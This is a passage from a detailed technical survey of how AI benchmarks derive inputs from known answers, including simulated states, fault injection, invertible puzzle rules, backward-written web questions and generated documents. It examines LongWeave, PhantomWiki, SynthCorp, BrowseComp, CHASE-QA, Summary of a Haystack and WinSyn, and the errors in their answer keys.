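The same formula can be used to estimate how many questions a model got right from its published score. The best sales score is 35.67%, from the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B. If the model attempted every question, it got about 22% right. If it attempted only questions that it got right, coverage and correctness are equal and the share is 35.67%. The true share should lie between these two figures, ignoring any penalty for truncated reports.

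The harmonic mean is zero whenever any submetric is zero, so a dictionary with the right entry and the right length but a zero for position scores zero overall. A task's score therefore depends on whether the benchmark applies the formula to each item or to the averages for the whole task, which Xiao and colleagues do not specify. If five of ten dictionaries are perfect and the other five score zero only for position, scoring each dictionary separately gives an average of 50%. Averaging the submetrics first gives 100% for existence and length and 50% for position, and the harmonic mean of those is 3/(1 + 1 + 2), or 75%.

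### What the models of 2025 scored

Each model answered 5,600 items, 200 for every task at each length. Xiao and colleagues chose 200 after testing Llama-3.1-8B on samples of different sizes and finding that the overall score moved by only about half a point once there were at least 100 items. They ran 23 models, two of them both with and without a reasoning phase, and in their checklist they describe the main scores as averages over multiple runs. The table shows a selection of the scores.

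| Model | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.86 | 59.25 | 52.85 | 42.28 | 54.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.81 | 54.93 | 50.61 | 42.12 | 50.87 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 57.71 | 56.89 | 49.54 | 38.45 | 50.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.44 | 56.17 | 49.20 | 35.75 | 50.39 |
| o3-mini | 62.06 | 56.12 | 43.04 | 30.66 | 47.97 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 56.18 | 50.30 | 37.65 | 25.03 | 42.29 |
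| LongWriter-glm4-9B | 24.55 | 23.11 | 20.69 | 18.48 | 21.71 |

There appear to be no published LongWeave scores for 2026 models, so the best overall score of 54.56% describes the state of the art in early 2025. Current models would probably do much better, especially if they could run code, because a short program can simulate a state machine or add up a sales table without mistakes.

All the models in the table scored lower as the target length grew, but some dropped far more than others. Between 1k and 8k, DeepSeek-R1 lost about a third of its score and o3-mini lost half. Llama 4 Maverick started eight points behind DeepSeek-R1 but lost only a quarter of its score, so the two ended level. LongWriter-glm4-9B, a model made for long outputs, wrote more than most models at the 8k setting but still scored near the bottom overall.

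Xiao and colleagues conclude that quality deteriorates with longer inputs, and that models struggle to turn them into long, coherent responses. Their design can't separate these causes. A sales report at the 8k setting requires the model to add up more transactions, answer more questions and write a longer text, and any of the three could lower the score. Most of the inputs also aren't very long. The maximum is 64k tokens, but about three quarters of the items have roughly 4k or fewer.

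Xiao and colleagues capped the output of most models at 8,192 tokens, which may also have lowered the 8k scores. Although the length settings are in tokens, the sample prompts at the 1k setting ask for about 1,024 words. If the prompts at the 8k setting likewise ask for 8,192 words, a full-length response in ordinary English prose would need around 11,000 tokens. Some reasoning models may have had to fit their reasoning under the cap too. The cap can't be the main problem for GPT-4o, whose average output at the 8k setting was below 1,000, whether counted in words or tokens.

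The overall score also averages seven very different measurements. The best result on each task was as follows.

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph reordering | 91.51 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Biography | 89.30 | o3-mini |
| Code fixing | 70.10 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Key-value dictionary | 60.14 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sales report | 35.67 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
| State machine | 33.06 | o3-mini |
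| News article | 31.76 | Qwen2.5-72B |

These percentages are not comparable across tasks. A score of 91.51 in paragraph reordering is a Kendall's tau of about 0.92, which means that about 96% of paragraph pairs are in the right order.

In the state machine task, a model can score low even when its accuracy per step is high. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time but never recovers from a mistake, because every later step starts from the wrong state. With an input of 400 symbols, it would on average complete only about 24% of the steps before its first mistake. A model that gets a third of the steps right may therefore know the rules and only occasionally misread a symbol.

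Qwen2.5-72B came first on the news task, but it was also the task's main judge. It led DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.2 points, and another model's news score changed considerably when Xiao and colleagues used a different judge, so the ranking is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-72B is better than DeepSeek-R1 at this task.

LongWeave also reports that large reasoning models consistently outperform general-purpose ones. The cleanest comparison is between the two models tested both with and without reasoning, and it shows a weaker effect. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 47.70 to 50.65, mostly because of a gain of almost 11 points on sales reports, but Qwen3-14B went from 45.85 to 45.64. Larger models generally did better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose from 26.22 for the 3B model to 43.91 for the 72B model.

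Xiao and colleagues compared the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 with variants that accept a million tokens of input, and found that overall scores were close. The variants did better on outputs of up to 4k tokens but worse at 8k, which suggests that training a model to read long texts doesn't teach it to write them.

### How the outputs failed

To find out what went wrong, Xiao and colleagues examined 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, 50 for each combination of task and length. GPT-5 assigned failure types, and people checked the labels. The counts add up to 1,233 failures, and the percentages are shares of that total.

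| Failure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the easy instructions and ignored harder ones | 375 | 30.4% |
| Never finished reasoning | 210 | 17.0% |
| Drifted from the instructions step by step | 172 | 14.0% |
| Left out required facts | 156 | 12.7% |
| Missed the target length | 153 | 12.4% |
| Calculated wrongly | 123 | 10.0% |
| Made up facts | 27 | 2.2% |
| Repeated itself | 17 | 1.4% |

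Calculation errors are more serious than their 10% share suggests, because most tasks require no calculation. Xiao and colleagues found them mostly in quantitative tasks such as the sales reports. The sample included only 200 sales reports, so if nearly all 123 calculation errors came from them, more than half of the reports had one.

When the model never finished reasoning, it often copied large parts of the input repeatedly, leaving little room for the answer. Xiao and colleagues had not limited the reasoning length, so a different setting might have prevented some of these failures. All the figures describe one model, and other models may fail differently.

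Xiao and colleagues state three limitations. Running the tested models is expensive because inputs and outputs are long. The model judge adds to the cost, and in their timing test it needed about 24 minutes for one news article at the longest setting. Any benchmark that uses a model judge on long outputs would have both problems, however its author obtained the answer key. The third limitation is that the tasks cover factual accuracy and structure but hardly any creative writing. This method makes that gap harder to close because a generator can only store a verifier for something definite, such as a name, a total or a position in a list.

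## Ways of deriving an input from a known answer

Most of LongWeave's scripts generate a fictional record and derive the rest of the item from it. Other benchmarks do this on a much larger scale, with fictional populations of up to a million people or the databases of a whole company. Instead of inventing a record, an author can also damage a correct object, such as a working program, or choose a fact about the real world and write a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check.

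### Text and answers from one hidden state

An early benchmark of this kind is bAbI, a set of 20 simple reading tasks that researchers at Facebook published in 2015. In many of them, a program simulates characters who walk between rooms and pick things up, turns their actions into short sentences, and asks where a character or object is. The program keeps track of every position, so it can look up the answer. A year later, CLEVR applied the idea to pictures. A script places cubes, spheres and cylinders in a scene and renders an image. Every question exists both in English and as a small program, such as one that selects the red cubes and counts them. Running that program on the scene's list of objects gives the answer.

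*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) does the same for a large collection of documents. It generates an imitation fan wiki with one short article for each fictional character. A program first builds family trees and then makes random pairs of people friends. It gives each person a name, a job, a hobby and a birth date that fits the family relations. Templates turn these facts into articles of about 160 tokens.

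The questions come from a grammar, a set of rules for nesting phrases inside each other. The rules can expand "Who is the friend of David?" into "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" For each question, the grammar also produces a matching query in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction. Prolog runs the query to find everyone in the population who fits.

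Suppose David is the only birdwatcher and has two friends, Maria and Tom. Maria's sister has two sons, Leo and Max, and Tom's brother has one son, Ivan. The articles mention only immediate relatives, so the word "nephew" never appears in them. Prolog applies the rule that a nephew is a sibling's son and returns Leo, Max and Ivan. The tested model has to list all three. If it names only Leo, its precision is 1 and its recall is ⅓, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × ⅓ ÷ (1 + ⅓), or 0.5.

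Gong and colleagues can make the test harder in two ways. Deeper nesting requires more reasoning steps, and "second cousin" alone takes five. A larger population makes the right articles harder to find, and at about 1,000 people or more, the wiki no longer fits in a 128,000-token context window. In their tests, Llama-3.3-70B's scores dropped as nesting depth or population size increased. They can also generate a new population for every evaluation, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

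The templates produce stilted text. A typical article contains sentences like "The job of David is a farmer." In early trials, Gong and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write the articles instead, but they found factual errors and went back to templates. The answers also depend on how the rules define each word. In ordinary English, the son of a wife's sister is also a nephew, but the Prolog rule excludes him. Unless the prompt explains this definition, a model may include him and lose points.

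### Checking answers against a log

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies with a program that places business events on a calendar and executes them in order. Routine events, such as a day's coffee sales, fill the company's tables. Disruptions, such as a new accounting policy or an added database column, complicate those tables. The events also produce memos, reports and a glossary. A log, hidden from the tested model, records each operation, its time and the reason for it. The researchers, who work at Google, generated data for seven companies and wrote 256 tasks. The largest company, a coffee chain, has about 1,400 tables.

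Each task has a gold program, a database query whose result is the reference answer. PhantomWiki generates the question and the query from the same grammar, so they match. In SynthCorp, language models draft both, then debate for up to five rounds whether the query answers the question. The query can still be wrong even though the hidden state is certain.

This happened in a task that asks for several figures about the coffee chain as of August 21, 2026, including the number of loyalty members in the Bronze tier. The correct number is 826, which can be found in a history table. The current membership table gives 880 because an event on August 26 overwrote its tiers. The first draft of the gold program used the current table, but in the debate the models found the August 26 event in the log and corrected the query. When Zhang, Garg and colleagues gave the finished task to Claude Opus 5.5,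 it answered 880 in all 12 runs. An author working only from the final tables could easily have stored 880 too, and the benchmark would then have marked that wrong answer as correct.

The example also weakens their argument that agreement with Opus confirms the reference answers. With direct access to the company's files, Opus matched those answers in 94% of runs, ignoring differences in format. But with the first draft of the loyalty query, Opus would have agreed with the answer key on Bronze members every time, and both would have been wrong. The log is much better evidence, and an automatic audit uses it to discard tasks whose queries contradict the recorded history or read outdated copies of a table.

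The log can also show that a question has two correct answers. Some of the chain's shops include a 7.25% tax in their prices. Because of rounding, removing the tax from each receipt and then adding up the results gives a different total from removing it from the sum. The totals differ by 24 to 35 cents, and an exact comparison would count one of them as wrong. The program therefore adds a more precise instruction to the question.

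The simulation itself still contains errors. A model judge found that 3.6% of the operations in the six smaller companies, and 7.1% in the largest, broke their specifications. In most of these cases, a model-written document contradicted the data, for example by giving a wrong status code. The reference answers are still correct for the data, because they come from running queries on the data as they are. But a tested model that relies on a faulty document may answer wrongly.

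### Running a query before writing the question

The hidden state can also come from real data. In *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) use over 2,000 real résumés to build GlobalQA, a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions that require counting, sorting or comparing across many documents. A program assembles a sequence of two to five steps and executes it before turning it into a question.

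For example, the program might find the résumés that mention budgeting and those that mention Python, then count the ones on both lists. If it counts 20, the benchmark stores "20" as the answer to the question of how many candidates have both skills. Nobody has to count résumés by hand, which would be slow and unreliable.

Luo and colleagues describe the answers as deterministic, provided that each step receives correct inputs. The search is the weak point because the program cannot determine on its own which résumés match. DeepSeek, a language model, goes through the whole collection to check the search results and add documents that the search missed. If 20 résumés match and DeepSeek has a 98% chance of recognising each one, it will find all 20 only about two thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Otherwise, the stored count will be too low unless a false match offsets the miss. The risk is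 higher for the roughly 43% of questions that draw on more than 20 documents.

GlobalQA thus reintroduces a small form of checklist extraction. A model no longer has to work out what an answer should contain, but it still has to read real text and judge it. The tested models also agree with the answer key too rarely to help confirm it. The best existing method that Luo and colleagues tried reached an F1 score of only 1.51 out of 100, and their own reached 6.63.

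### Damaging a correct object

An author can also start with something correct, damage it in a known way, and ask the tested system either to repair it or to decide whether it is faulty. LongWeave's paragraph-reordering and code-fixing tasks work like this.

Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of defects, is a convenient source of labels because whoever inserts a defect knows it is there. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) use it in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* for industrial controller programs, many of them written as ladder diagrams, a graphical notation that resembles electrical wiring. Their suite tests verification software, not language models, but anyone who labels programs as safe or unsafe faces the same difficulties.

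The suite has 50 tasks and 83 program versions, of which 49 are safe and 34 violate a stated requirement. For 36 versions, the program's design determines the label, for instance because its wiring prevents two outputs from being on together. Another 29 contain an injected fault. The remaining 18 labels are based on agreement between at least two verification tools, plus a manual audit.

Some of the programs control water tanks and come from two public collections that pair legitimate programs with malicious versions. Dantas and colleagues read the malicious code and found that it does not manipulate the valves, although the obvious requirement for a tank is a rule about them, for example that the inlet must stay shut when the tank is full. In one version, a certain sensor reading starts a loop that repeatedly multiplies a number by itself until it reaches a limit. Because the number starts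 at zero, it never reaches the limit, and the controller hangs.

The valve rule holds in both versions, so labeling by that rule would have marked every attack as safe. Only one version meets the requirement that the controller finish each pass through its program. An author can know where the damage is without knowing which requirement it breaks, and in this case somebody had to read the code to find out.

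An injected fault that demonstrably causes a failure shows that the altered program is unsafe, but it doesn't show that the original was safe, since the original may contain an unnoticed fault. Dantas and colleagues therefore rely on agreement between tools for safe versions whose design doesn't establish that they are safe. This is somewhat circular, because ESBMC-PLC, one of the tools used to establish the labels, is also the main tool they evaluate. They reduce the problem by requiring a second basis for every safe label, and an unrelated tool, nuXmv, confirmed all 24 labels in one group of simple programs.

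Sometimes even the meaning of a correct program is in dispute. Tools interpret a standard timer differently, so a program can be safe according to one tool and unsafe according to another. Dantas and colleagues mark 19 of the 50 tasks as candidates because no independent tool has confirmed their labels yet. Injected faults may also differ from the ones real programmers make. Both public collections contain only endless loops.

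### Rules that a program can undo

If a change can be undone exactly, a program can check it by undoing it. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to puzzles in which a model sees several inputs with their outputs, infers the rule and applies it to a new input. The reverse operation serves only to check the puzzle, and the tested model doesn't repair anything.

A language model writes a function *f* that implements the rule and a second function *g* to undo it. Another model supplies variations of the inputs. Running *f* produces all the outputs, including the answer. A program checks that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for each input in the item.

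One of the rules moves the elements of a list. For a list of length *n*, it takes the smallest number *k*, starting from 2, that has no common factor with *n*. The element at position *i* then moves to position *i* × *k*, and if the result is *n* or more, only the remainder after division by *n* counts. Positions start at 0. With five letters, *k* is 2:

| Letter | Old position | Calculation | New position |
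|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6, remainder 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8, remainder 3 | 3 |

The output is A D B E C. To undo it, *g* multiplies each new position by 3 and again takes the remainder. D, for example, moves from position 1 back to position 3.

Ma and colleagues prove that an item which passes this check has a unique solution. Their proof covers the function but not the puzzle, because the tested model sees only examples, and several rules may fit them. Any ordinary function gives one output per input, even if it can't be undone. Passing the check also shows that *f* doesn't turn two different inputs into the same output and that the two pieces of code agree, which catches many programming mistakes.

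Suppose the examples are lists of five, six and seven letters, for which *k* is 2, 5 and 2. A model could reasonably conclude that *k* is 2 for odd lengths and *n* − 1 for even ones. This rule fits every example, but for eight letters it gives 7, whereas the author's rule gives 3. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several rules can explain the same examples, and favour the simplest. However, the check can't identify the simplest rule, and people may disagree about which it is.

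Their results suggest that this ambiguity affects accuracy. Models did best on a set of variations with especially informative inputs, reaching 54.8% accuracy, almost three times the baseline. Ma and colleagues say this is because fewer rules fit such inputs. Other tasks may therefore be hard partly because their examples fit more than one rule, which could also be one reason people scored only 68.5% on a sample of the tasks. The best model scored 39.8% on that sample, but all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

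The method also excludes any rule that loses information, such as adding up the furniture shop's sales, because a total of 100 doesn't determine the six numbers that were added. It excludes sorting and counting for the same reason, although both are common in real work.

### Hard questions about real facts

The remaining method leaves the world as it is and generates only the question. The best-known example is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025 to test agents that search the web. Its writers started from a fact and wrote a question with that fact as its answer. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the 1,266 questions had to be difficult but have short, easily verified answers. The writers also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent failed to answer them.

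One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, received help from ascetics in his backstory, is known for his humour, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is the superhero Plastic Man. Someone who has the name can check every clue in a few minutes, but finding the name from the clues is hard because there are thousands of characters to consider and none of the clues is a good search term.

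In this procedure, the writer takes the answer from the web rather than computing it, then adds clues until only one answer seems to fit. Confirming that Plastic Man fits is easy, but ruling out everybody else would require checking every other character. More clues make a second answer less likely, but they can seldom exclude one.

Later audits found such cases. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected supporting documents for the questions so that researchers could test agents on a fixed set of pages instead of the changing web. They kept 830 questions and dropped most of the others for practical reasons, such as a page that was no longer accessible or a lack of evidence. But they removed 13 because the answer was ambiguous or several answers were valid. One asks for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum, but the forum credits three usernames.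 Another question, about a book whose author later returned to acting, was wrong because the writer and the actor are two people with the same name.

Even the questions that survived contained errors. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a program that flags suspicious items by checking candidate answers clue by clue. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each flagged item in a sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and they confirmed and corrected ten errors. Some items contradicted themselves, and others had more than one valid answer. Since they reviewed only flagged items, the true error rate in the sample is probably above 5%.

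Errors at this rate mattered little when most models failed most of the questions, but they matter now that the top models score about 90%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. If 5% of the full benchmark is faulty, faulty items could account for more than half of GPT-6 Astra's failures, and a one-point gap between two models means little.

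High scores also don't prove that the agents search well. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models on BrowseComp without tools. The best, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The answers are easy to check, for agents as well as question writers, so a model with broad knowledge can guess first and then confirm the guess on the web. In another experiment, the researchers let models search but removed every document that supported the answer. MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, far below its score without search. The model apparently gave up correct guesses when it couldn't confirm them.

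To prevent guessing, the researchers wrote 335 new questions in the same backward way, each depending on a fact less than 90 days old. They took the facts from regularly updated databases on subjects such as films, sports results and earthquakes, and avoided widely reported events. To look for other valid answers, they had several models propose candidates, then checked these by hand. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for the new questions as for the old ones. Later models will learn these facts in training, so researchers will have to keep writing new questions to preserve the advantage.

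### Labour, difficulty and naturalness

The table compares the three constructions in general terms.

| Construction | Human labour | Control over difficulty | Naturalness of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample a hidden state | High at the start, then almost none per item | Direct, through the number of steps and the amount of text | Low with templates, higher in a simulated company |
| Damage a correct object | Low if good originals exist, apart from deciding what each fault breaks | Good for the kind and number of faults, weaker for how hard they are to notice | As natural as the original, except for the fault |
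| Write a question about a real fact | High for every item | Indirect, by trying questions out on people and models | High, because the material is the web itself |

These methods differ greatly in how much labour they need. PhantomWiki can generate a population of 100,000 people, with articles and questions, in under six minutes on eight processor cores. A new rule for A2RBench costs 19 cents, and each further puzzle that uses it costs only half a cent. Chen, Ma and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of work by 14 students just to verify evidence for 1,005 existing questions, or about 24 minutes per question. For LiveBrowseComp, several people checked each new question, and three others tried to solve it. The researchers dropped the question as too easy if any of the three succeeded within half an hour.

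Difficulty is easiest to control when the author writes the generator. PhantomWiki's settings for nesting and population size don't depend on how good current models are, whereas BrowseComp's questions counted as hard because the models of early 2025 couldn't answer them. Difficulty is harder to control when a language model invents the tasks. In A2RBench, models scored higher on three-dimensional puzzles than on two-dimensional ones. Ma and colleagues found that the models writing the three-dimensional puzzles had given them simpler logic, so the extra dimension didn't make them harder.

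Generated data can be natural in some respects and not in others, as SynthCorp's bank shows. Zhang, Garg and colleagues compared the bank's data with records from a real Czech bank. The share of transactions at weekends was almost the same, at 28% and 29%. But the busiest fifth of accounts made only 29% of the transactions, compared with 37% in the real bank, and about 8% of the daily account balances didn't add up, whereas all the real ones did. The researchers consider such details secondary, because their tasks mostly test whether an agent can find the right table and apply the right rule. That seems reasonable for their purpose, but it wouldn't be for a test of fraud detection, where the model has to find unusual transactions and balances.

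A task built from real material can still be unnatural. Everything that BrowseComp's agents read is genuine, but one of its questions identifies Plastic Man through clues about ascetics and a limit on the number of episodes. Hardly anyone who wants to know about the character would start with those clues.

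## Writing documents around fixed facts

BrowseComp used documents that were already on the web, but an author who invents facts must also produce the documents that contain them. Templates like PhantomWiki's state facts reliably but produce stilted text, so authors who want believable emails or news reports usually have a language model turn the structured facts into prose and accept the risk of factual errors.

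Suppose the furniture shop's answer key lists Baker as the leader with 45, and a model writes a staff newsletter around the quarter's figures. The model may omit or alter a required fact, for example by praising Baker without giving an amount or by writing that Baker sold 45 desks. No reader could then recover the stored answer. The model may also add a fact that changes the answer. If it invents a last-minute order of 40 for Cole, Cole's total rises from 25 to 65, and a careful reader who names Cole is marked wrong.

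MuSR (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. Its pipeline samples facts and then has a language model write a story around them. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) cite it in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* as one of few predecessors. In CHASE-QA, their benchmark of questions about documents, a language model both invents the facts and writes the documents, and a second model checks the documents.

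### Hiding answer points in CHASE-QA

CHASE-QA imitates a search through a folder of mostly unhelpful documents. GPT-4o writes all the text. It first generates 500 scenarios in which someone needs information from a collection of documents, such as a student in New York consulting the laws on renting. It then writes two questions with answers for each scenario.

Each answer consists of three to six specific bullet points. GPT-4o has to assign each point to exactly one document and use at least three documents, which at this stage are little more than titles. For example, one question asks which regulations and financial support apply to starting an artisanal cheese business in Vermont. The answer has five points: a dairy processing licence, wastewater rules, sales tax on dairy products, a state loan programme and a grant for equipment. The grant doesn't have to exist in reality, because the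 tested model has to answer from the documents.

Next, GPT-4o writes four similar questions with their own answers, which serve as decoys. For the cheese question, the decoys include questions about a microbrewery licence and waste disposal rules in New York State. GPT-4o-mini, the checking model, decides whether each decoy would help answer the original question, even partly. The pipeline discards any that would, because the documents would then contain correct points that are missing from the answer key.

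GPT-4o writes the documents only after the points have been assigned. For each document, it makes up 10 to 12 unrelated points and mixes the assigned points in with them. A finished item has 11 documents on average, about three of which contain parts of the answer. The prompt sets a minimum of 700 words per document, but an item averages only 6,000 tokens in total, or about 550 tokens per document. GPT-4o evidently fell short of the required length much of the time, so there is little reason to trust its handling of the facts without checking.

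GPT-4o-mini checks the documents with two prompts. In the first, it receives a document and a single answer point, and judges whether the document mentions the point in a way that helps answer the question. In the second, it receives a document and the whole answer, and judges whether the document contains any other major point that belongs in the answer. Extra detail about a point already in the answer is allowed.

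Patel and colleagues reviewed 100 finished items by hand and found errors in six. One that they print is a question about new semiconductor materials for processors and the startups that have raised money to develop them. The answer key lists two materials, gallium nitride and molybdenum disulfide. But the document on gallium nitride also describes graphene as a material that could revolutionise processors, which GPT-4o-mini failed to detect. A response that includes graphene is better than the answer key, but the judge may mark it down for the extra material because it compares the response with the key.

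According to the researchers, the errors in CHASE-QA occur where the documents contain relevant information that the answer key lacks. They therefore consider recall, which measures only whether a response contains all the stored points, less affected than their main accuracy score, which also penalises irrelevant additions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 49.0% and an accuracy of 36.1%. If 6% of the items have incomplete keys, those items can explain at most about half of this 12.9-point difference.

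Both prompts also cover only one document at a time, so neither checks for contradictions between documents, such as when one recommends the state loan programme and another mentions in passing that it has closed.

### Repeating facts across a hundred documents

*Summary of a Haystack* scores citations as well as coverage, so Laban and colleagues needed to know exactly where each fact appeared in the documents. They built ten collections of 100 documents, with one topic per collection, such as three students discussing an exam. For each topic, a model generated around nine subtopics and roughly seven "insights" per subtopic. An insight is a specific statement with a number, date or name, for example that one student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes every morning.

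A program then draws a random set of insights for each document, and a model writes about 750 words that include all of them. Every insight appears in at least five documents. The tested system receives a question about one subtopic, such as managing stress, and the number of insights to report. It writes one bullet point for each insight and cites the documents that support it.

In the paper's worked example, the answer key has three insights. The summary fully covers the one about the Pomodoro study technique, which scores 100. It partly covers the second, mentioning Calm but not the 15 minutes each morning, which scores 50. It misses the third, about deep breathing exercises, which scores 0. Its coverage is the average of these scores, 50.

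The Pomodoro insight is in documents 8, 32, 79, 83 and 95, and the summary cites 79 and 80. One of its two citations is right, so precision is 0.5. It cites one of the five correct documents, so recall is 0.2, and the F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.29. The citations for Calm score 0.73. The joint score is the average of coverage times citation quality across the insights, which is (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0)/3, or about 22.

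Repetition makes coverage very robust against rendering errors. If the writing model independently lost one insight in 20, the chance of losing all five copies of the same insight would be about one in three million (0.05⁵). Repetition doesn't protect citation scores in this way. If an insight is missing from one of its five documents, a perfect summary cites the other four and scores only 0.89. If the insight leaks into a sixth document, a summary that cites all six scores 0.91. With about 62 insights and 100 documents, each collection has about 6,200 insight-document pairs, and the text has to match the plan for every pair.

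For the news collections, GPT-4o therefore checks each document for missing insights and for insights that belong elsewhere. If it finds either, it rewrites the document and checks again, up to five times. The discrepancies left after five rounds were mostly paraphrases and partial details. For the conversations, GPT-3.5 writes one chapter per insight, and GPT-4o checks that the chapter covers it. If it doesn't, GPT-3.5 tries again, up to ten times, but fewer than 1% of chapters needed five or more attempts.

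Laban and colleagues still think a perfect joint score is probably out of reach because some errors will have survived. They point to the good results of two human annotators as evidence that the collections are sound. But even though these annotators saw only relevant documents and had up to two hours per summary, their citation precision was 79%, so about a fifth of their citations pointed to documents where the plan didn't place the insight. Most of these were probably human mistakes, but some may have been correct citations of documents into which the insight had leaked.

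### Locking the answers before writing the emails

The documents in a haystack don't refer to each other, so a model can write each one separately. Office emails are harder to generate because people change their minds. A decision in Monday's email may no longer hold on Thursday, so an answer about the state of the project has to take both days' emails into account. In *WINSYN*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research India describe a pipeline for such emails.

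The pipeline starts from a short account of what happened over several months and expands it step by step. One such account is the October 2025 release notes of the code editor VS Code. From these, a model invents a team of 23 employees and splits their work into large projects, including a new overview of coding sessions. It then divides that project into tasks. In one task, employees Elena Morozova and Maya Chen build the default layout between August 22 and 25.

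The model then writes a diary entry for each task and working day, recording who did what, which problems came up and who solved them. These diaries are the hidden state. In one entry for August 22, for example, Morozova finds that an earlier decision leaves the behaviour of an optional layout unclear, and Chen settles the matter.

Next, the pipeline assembles the questions. Some are fixed, such as "What should I focus on at work today?", and a model writes others about who owns a piece of work or which problems remain. For a briefing or status report, the model drafts an answer from recent diary entries and summaries of older ones, lists the entries it relied on, and rewrites the answer using the full text of those entries. In a second call, a model checks the answer for claims that the diaries don't support. If it finds any, the pipeline tries again, and it drops the question after too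 many failures.

This step is also checklist extraction, but it works from short entries with labelled fields. The pipeline can use the task plan to select the relevant entries.

The pipeline freezes the answers before it writes the emails, one thread per task. The emails may add detail but must not change any answer. In one example, an employee asks how far a team has got in recalculating old figures under a new definition. According to the stored answer, the team has a first version of the workflow but must still settle several rules before it can switch over. If the model writing the emails had someone report that the switch happened on Friday, the stored answer would be wrong.

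To prevent this, the model sees the frozen answers that matter for the emails it is writing. For task *τ* and day *d*, these are the answers to the questions in the set

*Q*(*τ*, *d*) = {*q* : *q* is asked after *d*, concerns the same project as *τ*, and comes from someone who works on *τ*}.

Read literally, this definition misses some cases. On October 30, Avery Sinclair asks for the status of the complete project, but she isn't one of the two people working on the default layout. The model writing the emails about that layout therefore wouldn't be given the answer to her question. The lock does nothing to keep the emails consistent with the answer in this case, though they should still agree because both come from the diaries.

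The documents can also omit facts. The pipeline writes no email for a day when the diary records no problems, collaboration or progress notes. If an answer depends on another fact in that day's entry, that fact may not appear in any email.

A later step could reveal such a loss. A model links each sentence of an answer to the diary sentences it is based on, and links those to sentences in the emails. An answer sentence that can't be traced to an email is suspect. Sutradhar and colleagues list this check but give no rule for handling sentences that fail it. An answer sentence can also lack support in the emails even when both links are sound. Suppose a diary sentence says that Morozova finished the layout and Chen approved it. An answer may rely on the approval while the linked email mentions only that the layout is finished.

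The pipeline also adds distracting emails. Some are routine, such as out-of-office replies, and are added without a check. Others come from an invented team with a similar project, or contain a mistake that a later email corrects. For these, a model compares the stored answer with the answer implied by the enlarged set of emails.

The four datasets have 601 emails and 100 questions, and took about 25,000 calls to a language model, or roughly 250 per question. Much of that effort goes into repairs because, as Sutradhar and colleagues write, even the best models keep making subtle mistakes. A common one is a project description that mentions something that hasn't happened yet. The researchers give no error rate for the finished emails. The two email-checking prompts they print compare the emails with facts from the seed document and with the planned deliverables, but not with the frozen answers.

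They contrast their method with two other benchmarks of office search. In HERB (2025), human experts write the questions first, and simulated workflows then produce the evidence, which consists of 39,190 messages, documents and other records about 30 software products. Experts therefore control the questions directly. Because documents have several versions, a model must also work out which one is current. But the experts wrote the question templates and workflows for software companies and would have to redo much of that work for a hospital or a bank.

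DRBench plants its findings in files that don't otherwise change over time. Sutradhar and colleagues see this as a weakness because the tested model only has to collect facts, not track changes. It is an advantage when writing the documents, though, because a checker only needs to find one fact in one file. In HERB or WinSyn, an outdated statement may be deliberate, so the checker has to know which later document replaces it.

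### Comparing the text with the answer key

The easiest check is to search the text for the stored value. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *POLAR-Bench*, which tests whether an AI agent with access to someone's private papers tells an outsider only what it should. A program draws the person's attributes, such as an appointment type or an insurance number, and labels each one as needed for the task, protected or irrelevant. A language model writes them into a diary, an email or an intake note. The program then searches this text for every attribute, ignoring differences in punctuation and spacing. If an attribute isn't found, a model judge looks for a paraphrase of it.

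A match shows that the value is in the text, but not that the text uses it correctly. A search for "45" would match "Baker sold 45 desks", and a search for a drug would match a note that the patient has stopped taking it. The check also doesn't look for anything the writing model has added. The fallback for paraphrases can cause scoring errors, because the benchmark scores the agent's conversation by pattern alone. If a document contains an attribute only as a paraphrase and the agent repeats that paraphrase, the scoring program can miss the disclosure.

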